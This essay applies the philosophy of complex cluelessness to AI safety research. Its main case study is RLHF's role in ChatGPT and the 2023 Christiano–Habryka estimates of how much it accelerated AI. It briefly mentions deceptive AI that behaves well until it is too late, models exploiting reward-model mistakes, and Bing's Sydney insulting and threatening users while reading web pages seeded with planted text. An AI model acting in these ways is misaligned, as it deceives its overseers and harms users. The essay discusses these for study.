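# Complex cluelessness about the indirect effects of AI safety work

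## What it means not to know whether an action helps or harms

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence, both today's systems and much more powerful ones, less likely to do serious harm. Some of it has an awkward side effect, because better-behaved AI systems often sell better. Suppose a researcher finds a better way to train a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The chatbot misbehaves less, but customers also like it more, so the company earns more, buys more computing power and builds its next model sooner. Its competitors copy the technique and do the same. A colleague then asks the researcher whether the technique has made the world safer.

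*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a complaint by Dai (2025) that financial incentives often turn alignment work, the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals and values, into "product development in disguise". The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. The question is the sign of the work's effect, meaning whether the effect is positive or negative overall compared with not doing the work. Philosophers call it complex cluelessness when someone has specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

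### Effects, expectations and diffuse contributions

The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If another laboratory would have published the same technique six months later, the researcher's counterfactual effect is that the technique became available six months earlier, which reduces both the gain in safety and the commercial push. Nobody can observe the world without the work, so any figure for a counterfactual effect is an estimate. Some philosophers doubt that an act's actual consequences can carry so much moral weight. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls the foundations of theories based on actual consequences highly dubious, and considers whether probabilities could save those theories.

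The expected value of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the technique has a 70% chance of making the future better by 100 units and a 30% chance of making it worse by 100. Its expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40. The work may still turn out badly, but someone who trusts those numbers has a reason to do it.

The researcher cannot name a disaster that the technique prevented, so it is unclear where the 70% would come from. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), written before chatbots became a mass product, gave an influential answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss existential risk, the risk of an event that permanently curtails humanity's long-term potential, and they think it is a mistake to demand a direct link from each piece of research to one averted accident. Older methods of accident analysis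 traced a chain of events from a root cause to the failure. Engineers who study complex systems have largely abandoned that approach, because real failures involve feedback loops and many simultaneous causes. On the newer view, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions, and work can improve it through general factors such as methods, norms, expertise or the size of the field. A diffuse contribution is work that lowers risk in this way.

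Hendrycks and Mazeika list many such factors, including the attitudes of the people who build the systems, the cost of adding a safety feature, the quality of monitoring tools, and the staff and computing power that safety teams receive. They also argue for starting safety work early, citing an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Their example is anomaly detection, software that detects when a model meets an unfamiliar situation. Research on it began years before anyone had a very powerful system to protect, so the methods are more mature than they would otherwise be, and perhaps simple and reliable enough for lawmakers to write into regulation after a crisis.

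Small gains in reliability matter a lot on this account. An event that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) "nines" of reliability, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If existential catastrophes arrived at random at a constant rate, each further nine would divide the probability of permanent failure by ten and make civilisation last ten times as long on average. The formula does not show how much of a nine any particular technique adds, and for most techniques nobody has an estimate.

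The reasoning is persuasive, but it applies equally to diffuse harms. Hendrycks and Mazeika also list productivity pressure and competition between companies as things that lead teams to cut corners, and a technique that makes chatbots more profitable could plausibly intensify both. A researcher who takes credit for slightly improving safety culture can hardly refuse blame for slightly speeding up the race just because the link is indirect.

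### Lenman's objection

The worry that indirect effects swamp intended ones is older than AI safety. James Lenman raised it in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) as an objection to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on its consequences. Shiller quotes Lenman's central story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A century before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit kills everyone in a village except one pregnant woman, an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, whom he spares on a whim. Lenman suggests that, by the consequentialist's standards, perhaps the bandit should not have spared her.

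The mechanism behind this strange-looking case is ordinary. Any act that changes who meets whom, or even when a couple conceives a child, changes who exists in the next generation, and those people change who exists in the one after. Shiller notes that Hitler had on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ lines of ancestry back to the woman's generation. That is far more than the number of people then alive, so most people of that era with any descendants in the twentieth century were among his ancestors.

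MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out the argument. Many morally important acts, and many trivial ones, have massive unforeseeable effects, far larger than their foreseeable ones. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, it is almost impossible to tell whether most acts are right. That would include Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which also changed who would later exist. But that decision was undoubtedly wrong, so consequentialism must be false.

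The same notes contain a reply to the drop-in-the-ocean step: a human life does not lose value just because other lives are also at stake. This is right, and it applies to safety research too. If a technique prevents harm this year, preventing that harm counts in full, however large the unknown effects may be. The unknown effects are a problem only if their expected value could outweigh this benefit.

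### Why an old lady crossing the road is not a problem

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, asked exactly when they do. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, begins by conceding a good deal to Lenman. One might hope that the effects of an act fade with time like ripples on a pond, but if the act changes who is born, they grow. Nor can one rely on the good and bad effects cancelling out. In a random walk, where each step goes up or down by one unit with equal probability, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps; after 10,000 steps it averages about 80 units. A long series of independent good and bad effects behaves in the same way, and its total will almost never land near zero. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one of two acts will in fact have the better consequences. (Shiller dissents here. If nature contains enough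 genuine chance, later events may shuffle the future as one shuffles a deck, and it then makes little difference which card lay on top beforehand.)

Even when we don't know an action's distant effects, they can cancel out in expected value. Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The delay might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But walking past might do so in the same way, and there is no reason to think one story more likely than the other. Let v₁ and v₂ be the values of two possible futures, and q the probability of each story. The pair of stories then adds q(v₁ − v₂) + q(v₂ − v₁) = 0 to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping, so only the foreseeable benefit to the old lady remains. Simple cluelessness means not knowing an action's distant effects when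 every story of harm has an equally plausible mirror story of benefit.

The step from "no reason to favour either" to "equally probable" relies on the principle of indifference, which Lenman and many other philosophers reject. Applied without restriction, the principle leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about its colour, the principle gives a probability of one half that the book is red, since it is either red or not. If the possibilities are instead divided into ten colours, the probability is one tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. People rightly use some version of it when they assign equal chances to the two sides of an unexamined coin, as do statisticians when they analyse a medical trial starting from a flat prior, which favours no result in advance. Elinor Mason had already argued in *Consequentialism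 and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that practical reasoning as a whole would collapse without the principle.

Greaves admits that nobody has stated the correct restriction, so her defence rests on an intuition about cases. The intuition is very strong in the old lady's case, because the story remains exactly as plausible if you swap the two acts.

### Complex cluelessness

Some cases fail that test. Greaves describes them by three conditions on a pair of acts, A and B:

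1. Some reasons suggest that A's unforeseeable effects will tend, systematically, to be much better than B's.
2. Other reasons suggest that B's will tend to be much better than A's.
3. How to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other is unclear.

Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. One of its favourite charities, the Against Malaria Foundation, hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators recommend it mainly on the basis of how many deaths of children under five the nets prevent. But a child who survives adds a person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children, and lower child mortality also changes how many children other families choose to have. The total effect on population size could matter far more than the benefit to the child, and there are serious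 arguments both that a larger population is bad and that it is good.

The principle of indifference does not resolve this uncertainty. The arguments that the world has too many people rest on different evidence and mechanisms from the arguments that it has too few. No sensible rule of reasoning requires a person to give a claim a probability of one half merely because the arguments about it are inconclusive.

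Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, is less pessimistic about the bednet case. If nets do harm in some systematic way, researchers can look for it. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined whether nets breed insecticide-resistant mosquitoes, distort local markets, cause problems of unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and judged that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefit. This reply works because bednets have a long record of use in many places. Friederich does not extend it to efforts to shape the far future, where several reliable causal paths interact and nobody can run a trial. One of his examples is research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which might limit warming or might increase it by weakening the will to cut emissions.

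### Does the distinction hold?

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes, because a supposedly simple case, helping an old lady across the road, contains a complex one. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable, and some of them may become effective altruists, whose donations are the standard example of complex cluelessness. Walking past her has no matching chain of effects, because it gives her no story about kindness to pass on. Yim expects that most acts affecting other people would also turn out to be complex on inspection.

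Friederich makes a similar observation but draws a milder conclusion. Helping the lady changes the probability that, five years later, one has become her friend or fallen in love with her son, so not every unforeseen effect can be equally likely whether or not one helps. He proposes calling cluelessness simple whenever there is no reason to expect one act's unforeseeable effects to be systematically and substantially better than the other's. He thinks simple and complex cluelessness usually differ in whether the causal link is sensitive, so that small changes in circumstances would break it, or holds across a wide range of circumstances. He grants that this is a matter of degree.

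Treating the difference as one of degree seems the best response to Yim, though it has a problem. The grandchildren story is far-fetched, but a small probability multiplied by a very large stake can still be large, so a person who ignores such stories needs some reason beyond their being unlikely. One practical reason is that anyone can invent hundreds of them for any decision, and the time spent weighing them would almost certainly do more good elsewhere. That reason does not show which act has the higher expected value.

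Safety research is far from the disputed borderline cases. A more useful chatbot leads to more revenue and investment through an ordinary commercial mechanism, which would operate in many different circumstances. It is hardly credible that declining to improve the chatbot would have the same effect.

Greaves herself raises a different doubt. Her three conditions also fit decisions about which degree to take or whether to have children, and most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. So either the distress that some effective altruists feel is excessive, or the conditions miss what is special about their situation, and she leaves open which.

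### Three ways of being unsure of the sign

People who say they do not know whether safety work helps can mean quite different things. Suppose a project will improve the future by 100 units if its safety benefits outweigh its side effects, and worsen it by 100 units otherwise. If p is the probability that the benefits outweigh the side effects, the project's expected value is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100.

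One person is confident that p is about 0.7. The expected value is +40, and it stays positive for any value of p above one half, so this person can be confident that the project is good in expectation despite a 30% chance that it turns out badly. Most ordinary decisions under risk are like this. The possibility that the project might backfire is no objection to it, because the 30% already includes that possibility.

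Another person has thought hard and settled on p = 0.51. The expected value is +2, but lowering p by two percentage points would make it −2. The standard advice is to favour the project slightly and, if the stakes justify the effort, to look for more evidence first. This person has a definite answer at any given time, though they may change sides so often that an observer might conclude they never had one.

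A third person finds that the evidence does not support any single value of p. Anything from 0.4 to 0.6 seems defensible, and choosing a point within that range would be arbitrary. The expected value then runs from −20 to +20, so its sign is indeterminate. Greaves explores this reading of complex cluelessness using imprecise credences, which represent a state of belief by a set of probability functions. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) derives cluelessness from unawareness, the fact that people have not even thought of many possible consequences.

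An indeterminate expected value differs from an expected value of zero, though the two are easy to confuse. Greaves makes the contrast with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good options because it cannot choose. When two options are exactly equal, one can pick either without worry, and any small advantage settles the choice. If the project's expected value were zero, adding one unit would make doing it better than not doing it. But if its expected value is indeterminate between −20 and +20, adding one unit only shifts the range to −19 to +21, which still includes both negative and positive values.

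Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational person always has one exact probability for every claim, so they deny that anyone ought to be in the indeterminate position. They think the third person has not finished thinking and will end up with a secure sign, a fragile sign or an exact tie. The dispute matters in practice because gathering a little more evidence and following the result is much better advice for someone with a fragile sign than for someone with an indeterminate one.

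### Safer, or better?

The question "Is the world safer for it?" also conflates two changes, each of which might be positive or negative: the change in the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, and the change in the total value of the future. Let c be the probability of catastrophe, G the expected value of the future if none occurs and B its expected value if one does. The expected value of the future is then (1 − c)G + cB, and a piece of work can change c, G and B.

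Suppose a future without catastrophe is worth 100, a future with one is worth 0, and the work lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If nothing else changes, the expected value of the future rises from 90 to 91. Now suppose the work also concentrates power over AI in a few hands, so that even a future without catastrophe is worth only 98. The expected value is then 0.91 × 98, or about 89.2, which is lower than the original 90 even though catastrophe is less likely. Work that slightly raises the risk can also make the future better overall if it brings large benefits sooner.

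A person can be fairly sure that a technique makes catastrophe less likely and still be clueless about its total effect. The size of this gap depends partly on how catastrophe is defined. Hendrycks and Mazeika count anything that permanently curtails humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, c would include a sufficiently bad concentration of power, but not smaller changes in how good the future is. Arguments for safety research usually concern the probability of catastrophe, whereas Lenman and Greaves write about total value, and it is much harder to tell whether an action raises or lowers that.

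Greaves's three conditions fit safety research in general on either measure. There are reasons to expect its indirect effects to be good, since it can make safety features cheaper, train people and leave tested methods ready for a crisis. There are also reasons to expect harm, since the same research can increase general AI ability, and Friederich warns that trying to lead AI development for safety's sake could bring powerful systems before anyone knows how to align them. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons, because that depends on how fast AI advances and whether safeguards will work on more capable systems, both of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds uncertain.

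## How far research on human feedback sped up commercial AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good case for testing whether anyone can measure these side effects. Researchers who worried about dangerous AI developed much of it, and it helped produce ChatGPT, which set off the commercial boom. In 2023, two people who knew the history well publicly debated, with numerical estimates, how much sooner very powerful AI would arrive as a result. The size of this acceleration is the first question, and whether a week of it does harm is a separate one.

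### How the training works

A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It gains a lot of knowledge this way, but it only learns to continue documents. If a user types a question, the model may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Nobody can write a formula for an answer the user would be glad to have, so RLHF relies on people's judgments instead.

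Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the modern recipe on simulated robots and Atari video games. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each clip a score r:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

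If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that A is chosen is 50%; if A leads by one point, it is about 73%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. During reinforcement learning, the system then tries things, the reward model scores them, and training makes whatever scored well more likely.

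The reward model makes the method practical by reducing how much people have to judge. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch, but in these experiments people judged less than 1% of it. With 700 human comparisons, each taking a few seconds, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. About an hour of feedback taught one to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a scoring formula. The Atari results were more mixed. Because a system can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, the researchers kept collecting new comparisons during training.

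Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. Some 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's own outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This used about 33,000 prompts.
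3. Reinforcement learning trained the model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, on about 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels.

Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary imitation and long predates RLHF. RLHF adds the rankings and the reinforcement learning, and much of the argument about its commercial importance is over how much they help. The human feedback is also noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models correctly predicted the choices of people outside their training group about 70% of the time.

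### From a safety idea to a product

Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on human feedback, explains why he did it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He dates his first post on the subject to 2015. His essay *Efficient feedback* illustrates the core idea with a question-answering system. If the system learns only from example answers written by people, it has to answer as a person would, even where it could do better or should admit ignorance. Scoring the system's own answers avoids this, but people must keep supplying new scores as the system changes, which is expensive. Christiano therefore suggested training an evaluator to predict the scores and using it to train the system. He thought that more human involvement in training generally made AI easier to control, and that its cost was holding back research on control.

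Christiano never expected plain RLHF to be enough for very powerful systems. People cannot reliably judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 took no interest in these deeper problems because they thought training with expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons. A working version of RLHF would remove that objection and supply parts for more ambitious schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

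The 2017 paper came out of Christiano's first project as a full-time OpenAI employee. He had considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more persuasive. A prototype with language models that summer did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which in 2019 completed its first language-model project, on continuing text in a given style and summarising. In a second paper in 2020, the team improved the summaries enough that, to Christiano, the method seemed ready for production. Some of the team began turning it into a product, and Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

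In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that its InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, through which developers pay to use its models. The company wrote that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. An early version had been available on the API since January 2021.

The test results explain the commercial interest. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Raters also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what the source text contains, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.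 The gains on harm were smaller. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and had mostly become better at following instructions. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 with human feedback also took less than 2% as much computing as the original training. The original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the supervised fine-tuning 4.9 and the reinforcement learning 60. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine running at a thousand trillion operations a second. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had improved helpfulness more than making the model 100 times larger would have. They suggested that aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training bigger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

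A capabilities externality is a gain in general AI ability that arises as a side effect of safety research. InstructGPT only partly fits this definition. OpenAI described the training as a way to unlock abilities GPT-3 already had, and the model at first did slightly worse on some standard tests, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. They did this for safety, because developers would be tempted to use an unaligned model if the aligned one performed worse. Since commercial appeal was part of the safety plan from the start, it is hard to call it a side effect.

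The models that OpenAI sold differed slightly from those in the paper. A footnote to the January 2022 announcement mentions a "slightly different training method". According to comments under Christiano's post that cite OpenAI's list of models, text-davinci-002, a successor that developers used during 2022, was trained by supervised fine-tuning on outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was instead trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model and was released only days before ChatGPT.

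OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free public website on 30 November 2022. In February 2023, Reuters reported an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, about two months after launch. About 13 million people a day visited it that month, more than twice as many as in December. The analysts could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster.

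RLHF remains part of how companies train chatbots in 2025 and 2026, but it is now one of several methods. Developers often have another AI model rate responses using written principles. A growing share of the effort goes into reinforcement learning that rewards results a program can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or code that passes its tests. Human comparisons are still useful for things a program cannot check, such as tone or when to refuse a request. Companies seldom publish how much each method contributes, so RLHF's commercial value would be even harder to estimate now than it was in 2023.

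### The 2023 estimate, step by step

Christiano's post defended his work on RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged it in the comments. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano found the figure totally unreasonable at first, and asked how much money Habryka thought was going into AI.

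Habryka estimated that investment in AI for 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and organisations and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He supposed that annual investment might vary by about 50% depending on market conditions and on which products succeeded, and that products accounted for half of this variation. The variation due to products would then be a quarter of total investment, or $50 billion to $125 billion. He had estimated ChatGPT's effect at $10 billion, which is 8% to 20% of that amount, and this share seemed plausible to him for the biggest AI product in years. After seeing the user numbers, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

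$10 billion is 2% of a total investment of $500 billion, or 5% of $200 billion. Christiano was "probably happy to agree" when the figure was stated as a share of all investment, but he had been thinking of a much narrower kind.

Christiano guessed that 2 to 5% more investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, by one to two weeks, or by under a week if the increase lasted only one year. He gave no derivation, but a simple model shows that the size is reasonable. If investment grows by a factor g every year, raising it permanently by a fraction x makes it reach each level ln(1 + x)/ln(g) years earlier. When investment doubles every year, a 2% rise brings each level forward by about 1.5 weeks and a 5% rise by about 3.7 weeks. Progress also depends on ideas, skilled people and chip factories, which extra money cannot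 speed up proportionally, so the true acceleration should be smaller.

Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was unusually dangerous because much more of it would go directly toward AGI than of AI spending in general. He guessed a multiplier of 3 to 5, which turns one to two weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. His final estimate was somewhat higher because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies, and for the extra investment attracting more.

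The guesses are easy to mix up, since they concern different things:

| What is supposed to have caused the acceleration | Whose guess | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more AI investment, for one year only | Christiano | under 1 week |
| 2–5% more AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT, all effects included | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| ChatGPT, all effects included | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
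| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days |

Christiano guessed that his work on both RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, so the two halves of his guess agree. The guess is not direct evidence about ChatGPT, which other people built after he had left.

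Estimating RLHF's effect from the guesses for ChatGPT also requires a guess at how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Habryka said at least half, which on his figures means RLHF brought powerful AI closer by 4 to 8 weeks or more. Christiano thought the share was far smaller. Both agreed that ChatGPT brought powerful AI closer, and their figures for ChatGPT's effect differ by less than a factor of twenty even at the extremes. This is close agreement by the standards of questions about the far future, though each figure is a guess multiplied by other guesses.

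### Would supervised training have done as well?

Christiano argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded mainly because it was built for ordinary users to talk to, whereas earlier models were built for developers; because it was very easy to try; and because the public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3.

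The InstructGPT experiment counts against Christiano's view, at least as a claim about quality. Ouyang and colleagues compared the full method with supervised training alone on the same model, and raters preferred the full method 73.4% of the time. Christiano granted during the exchange that supervised fine-tuning is worse. But it is not known how much revenue such a preference produces. People who prefer one chatbot three times out of four might still have used the other in large numbers if it had been the only one available.

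Comparing the products favours Christiano. Habryka was wrong to claim at first that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Other commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shared a newer and stronger underlying model, known as GPT-3.5. One person who had worked with the models almost daily for a year noticed a great leap from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, which had the better underlying model and supervised training on highly rated outputs. The same person found the improvement from there to text-davinci-003, which introduced reinforcement learning, much less clear. Christiano had likewise seen side-by-side tests suggesting a real but modest difference. However, a commenter who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was plainly better at conversation from the first day. These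 are anecdotes, and OpenAI may have changed the training data as well as the method between versions.

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which became known by its internal name, Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if the guess was right, Sydney had been trained with the next best method available, and he called the result economically unviable. Companies care a great deal about avoiding embarrassment, so a method that prevents it might be worth billions to them even if it hardly improved the average answer.

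The guess has held up only in part. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, which fits Branwen's suspicion that Sydney was something newer than ChatGPT but does not establish how the model was fine-tuned. Even if nobody used RLHF, Sydney is a poor test of supervised training in general. One commenter noted that it repeated itself constantly, a fault that neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA had, though both were trained without reinforcement learning. This suggests that Microsoft did the fine-tuning badly. Sydney also read web pages while it talked, and users planted text for it to find. Sydney does show that a strong model with poor fine-tuning can be a public embarrassment, but not that only RLHF could have prevented this.

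Much also depends on what "RLHF" includes. If it means only the reinforcement learning step, its share of ChatGPT's success was probably well under half, because the underlying model and the free website contributed so much. But text-davinci-002 was also trained on outputs that people had rated, and some researchers use "RLHF" broadly enough to cover that. The same OpenAI programme had built up the pool of contractors, the rating instructions and the practice of training on human judgments. A fair estimate of the research's effect should count some of this too, which makes Habryka's "at least half" less far-fetched.

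### Would someone else have built it?

How much this research sped up commercial AI depends on what other people would have done without it. Christiano thought RLHF was certain to arrive eventually, and the history partly supports him. Christiano, Leike and colleagues list many earlier studies of learning from human ratings or rankings, going back to at least 2011, and describe their algorithm as following the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. They applied that approach at a larger scale. By 2021 other groups were also teaching language models to follow instructions by supervised training on collections of standard language tasks, although Ouyang and colleagues found that raters much preferred InstructGPT to models trained on two of those collections.

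Habryka replied that before ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of the same people worked there. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which helps his case. However, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. Geoffrey Irving had moved there from OpenAI and helped build it, so it was hardly an independent discovery.

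They also disagreed about John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. Christiano was sure that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who wanted to make useful things, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without any help. Habryka thought that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to commercial use. Neither claim can be tested, because both concern what Schulman would have done if events in 2019 had gone differently.

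Habryka also recalled an earlier argument, though he said he might be misremembering it. In conversations before ChatGPT, Christiano had reasoned that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial AI, people who wanted to make money from AI would already be working on RLHF. Since they weren't, he thought a lack of it was probably not the obstacle. If Habryka's memory is right, the precedent is uncomfortable, because the inventor of almost any profitable technique could have reassured themselves with the same reasoning shortly before it became profitable.

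Christiano argued more generally that we should expect safety researchers to cause only a small part of the field's progress, because they are a small part of the field and do not try to speed it up. That is a sensible starting point, but he accepted that the details of a particular case can overturn it. Training on human feedback might be such a case, because it improved performance on customers' own tasks more than a hundredfold increase in model size did, with under 2% of the compute.

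RLHF research most likely brought the technique forward by several months to a few years. It might have brought ChatGPT's effect on investors forward by much less. Christiano thought the public would have discovered anyway how good language models had become, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. He therefore preferred to ask how much investment had moved forward, and by how long. If ChatGPT added $10 billion a year and GPT-4 would have added the same amount starting fifteen weeks later, the difference in total investment is about $2.9 billion. The calculation fails if a launch without a free chatbot would have impressed far fewer people.

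### Is there enough credit to go round?

Christiano had another objection to the $10 billion figure. Many things affected how much money went into AI in 2023, including the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and GPT-3. He argued that the sources of variance must add up to "100% of the variance in AI investment, not 100000%", so they can't all be credited with a huge effect.

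This is a useful check on assigning credit one cause at a time, but Christiano soon pointed out a weakness in it himself, which is that effect sizes don't add up the way variances do. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, its variance is 100² = 10,000 in units of billions squared. A cause that moves investment up or down by $10 billion, Habryka's figure, accounts for 10² = 100 of those units, or 1% of the variance, so there is room for a hundred independent causes of that size.

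Counterfactual effects need not add up to the total effect. Another commenter gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company, so the two effects add up to twice the total. ChatGPT may well be similar. It needed a strong underlying model, training that made the model pleasant to use and a decision to put it on a free website, and perhaps it would have flopped if any one of these had been missing. Each would then have a counterfactual effect equal to most of the total. The counterfactual effect is still the right quantity for someone deciding whether to do a piece of work, but it is a mistake to treat the sum of different people's counterfactual effects as the harm done by the whole group.

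### What happened to investment afterwards

Actual spending casts some doubt on the base figure. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025, including buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. If the four biggest spenders did not reach that total until 2025, the top of Habryka's range for 2023 was probably too high, even though he also counted start-ups, salaries and governments. A commenter suspected this at the time. He calculated that for each of four companies to invest $50 billion in a year, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, and he guessed that the big companies together would spend closer to $50 billion. An extra $10 billion would have been a 20% increase on that figure.

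A smaller base therefore strengthens Habryka's conclusion, if the $10 billion figure is right. Growth since then weakens it, because $10 billion is only about 1.4% of the $725 billion the four companies are expected to spend in 2026. But a fixed sum may be the wrong way to describe the effect. If ChatGPT raised investment by 2 to 5% in every year since its release, it would account for roughly $15 billion to $36 billion of their spending in 2026 alone.

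The boom is consistent with either description. People who think ChatGPT started it will see hundreds of billions of dollars as evidence that both men guessed far too low, while people who think language models were about to become valuable whatever OpenAI did will conclude that investors were responding to the technology and would have done so a few months later. The figures do show that the stakes were larger than $10 billion suggests, so a small error about how much sooner ChatGPT made the boom happen matters more than it seemed to in 2023.

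### Why "others would have done it" cuts both ways

Researchers often defend work with commercial side effects by arguing that someone else would have done it anyway. One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF regardless, Christiano's work on it had no net effect, good or bad, and that if they would not have, the work was harmful because it advanced capabilities. Habryka recalled that in the years before ChatGPT, people had instead argued to him that their work on RLHF made a real difference and quite plausibly would not have happened otherwise.

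Suppose research makes a technique available m months early, and each of those months does b units of good through safety and h units of harm through faster commercial development. The net effect is m(b − h). If b is 3 and h is 2, the net effect is +24 when the technique arrives 24 months early and +2 when it arrives 2 months early. If h is 4 instead, the figures are −24 and −2. If other researchers would soon have developed the technique anyway, m is smaller, but this doesn't change whether the net effect is good or bad. It shrinks the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, so a researcher can't use it to discount the harm without also discounting the benefit.

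Christiano replied that doing things "sooner and in a different way matters". He thought this was the main effect of anyone's work in most of science and engineering. By the commenter's logic, he argued, even scaling up language models would count as neutral, since somebody else would have done it too. He also rejected the other half of the dilemma, arguing that if RLHF would not have arrived without him, its harm was real but one would still have to weigh it against an equally real benefit.

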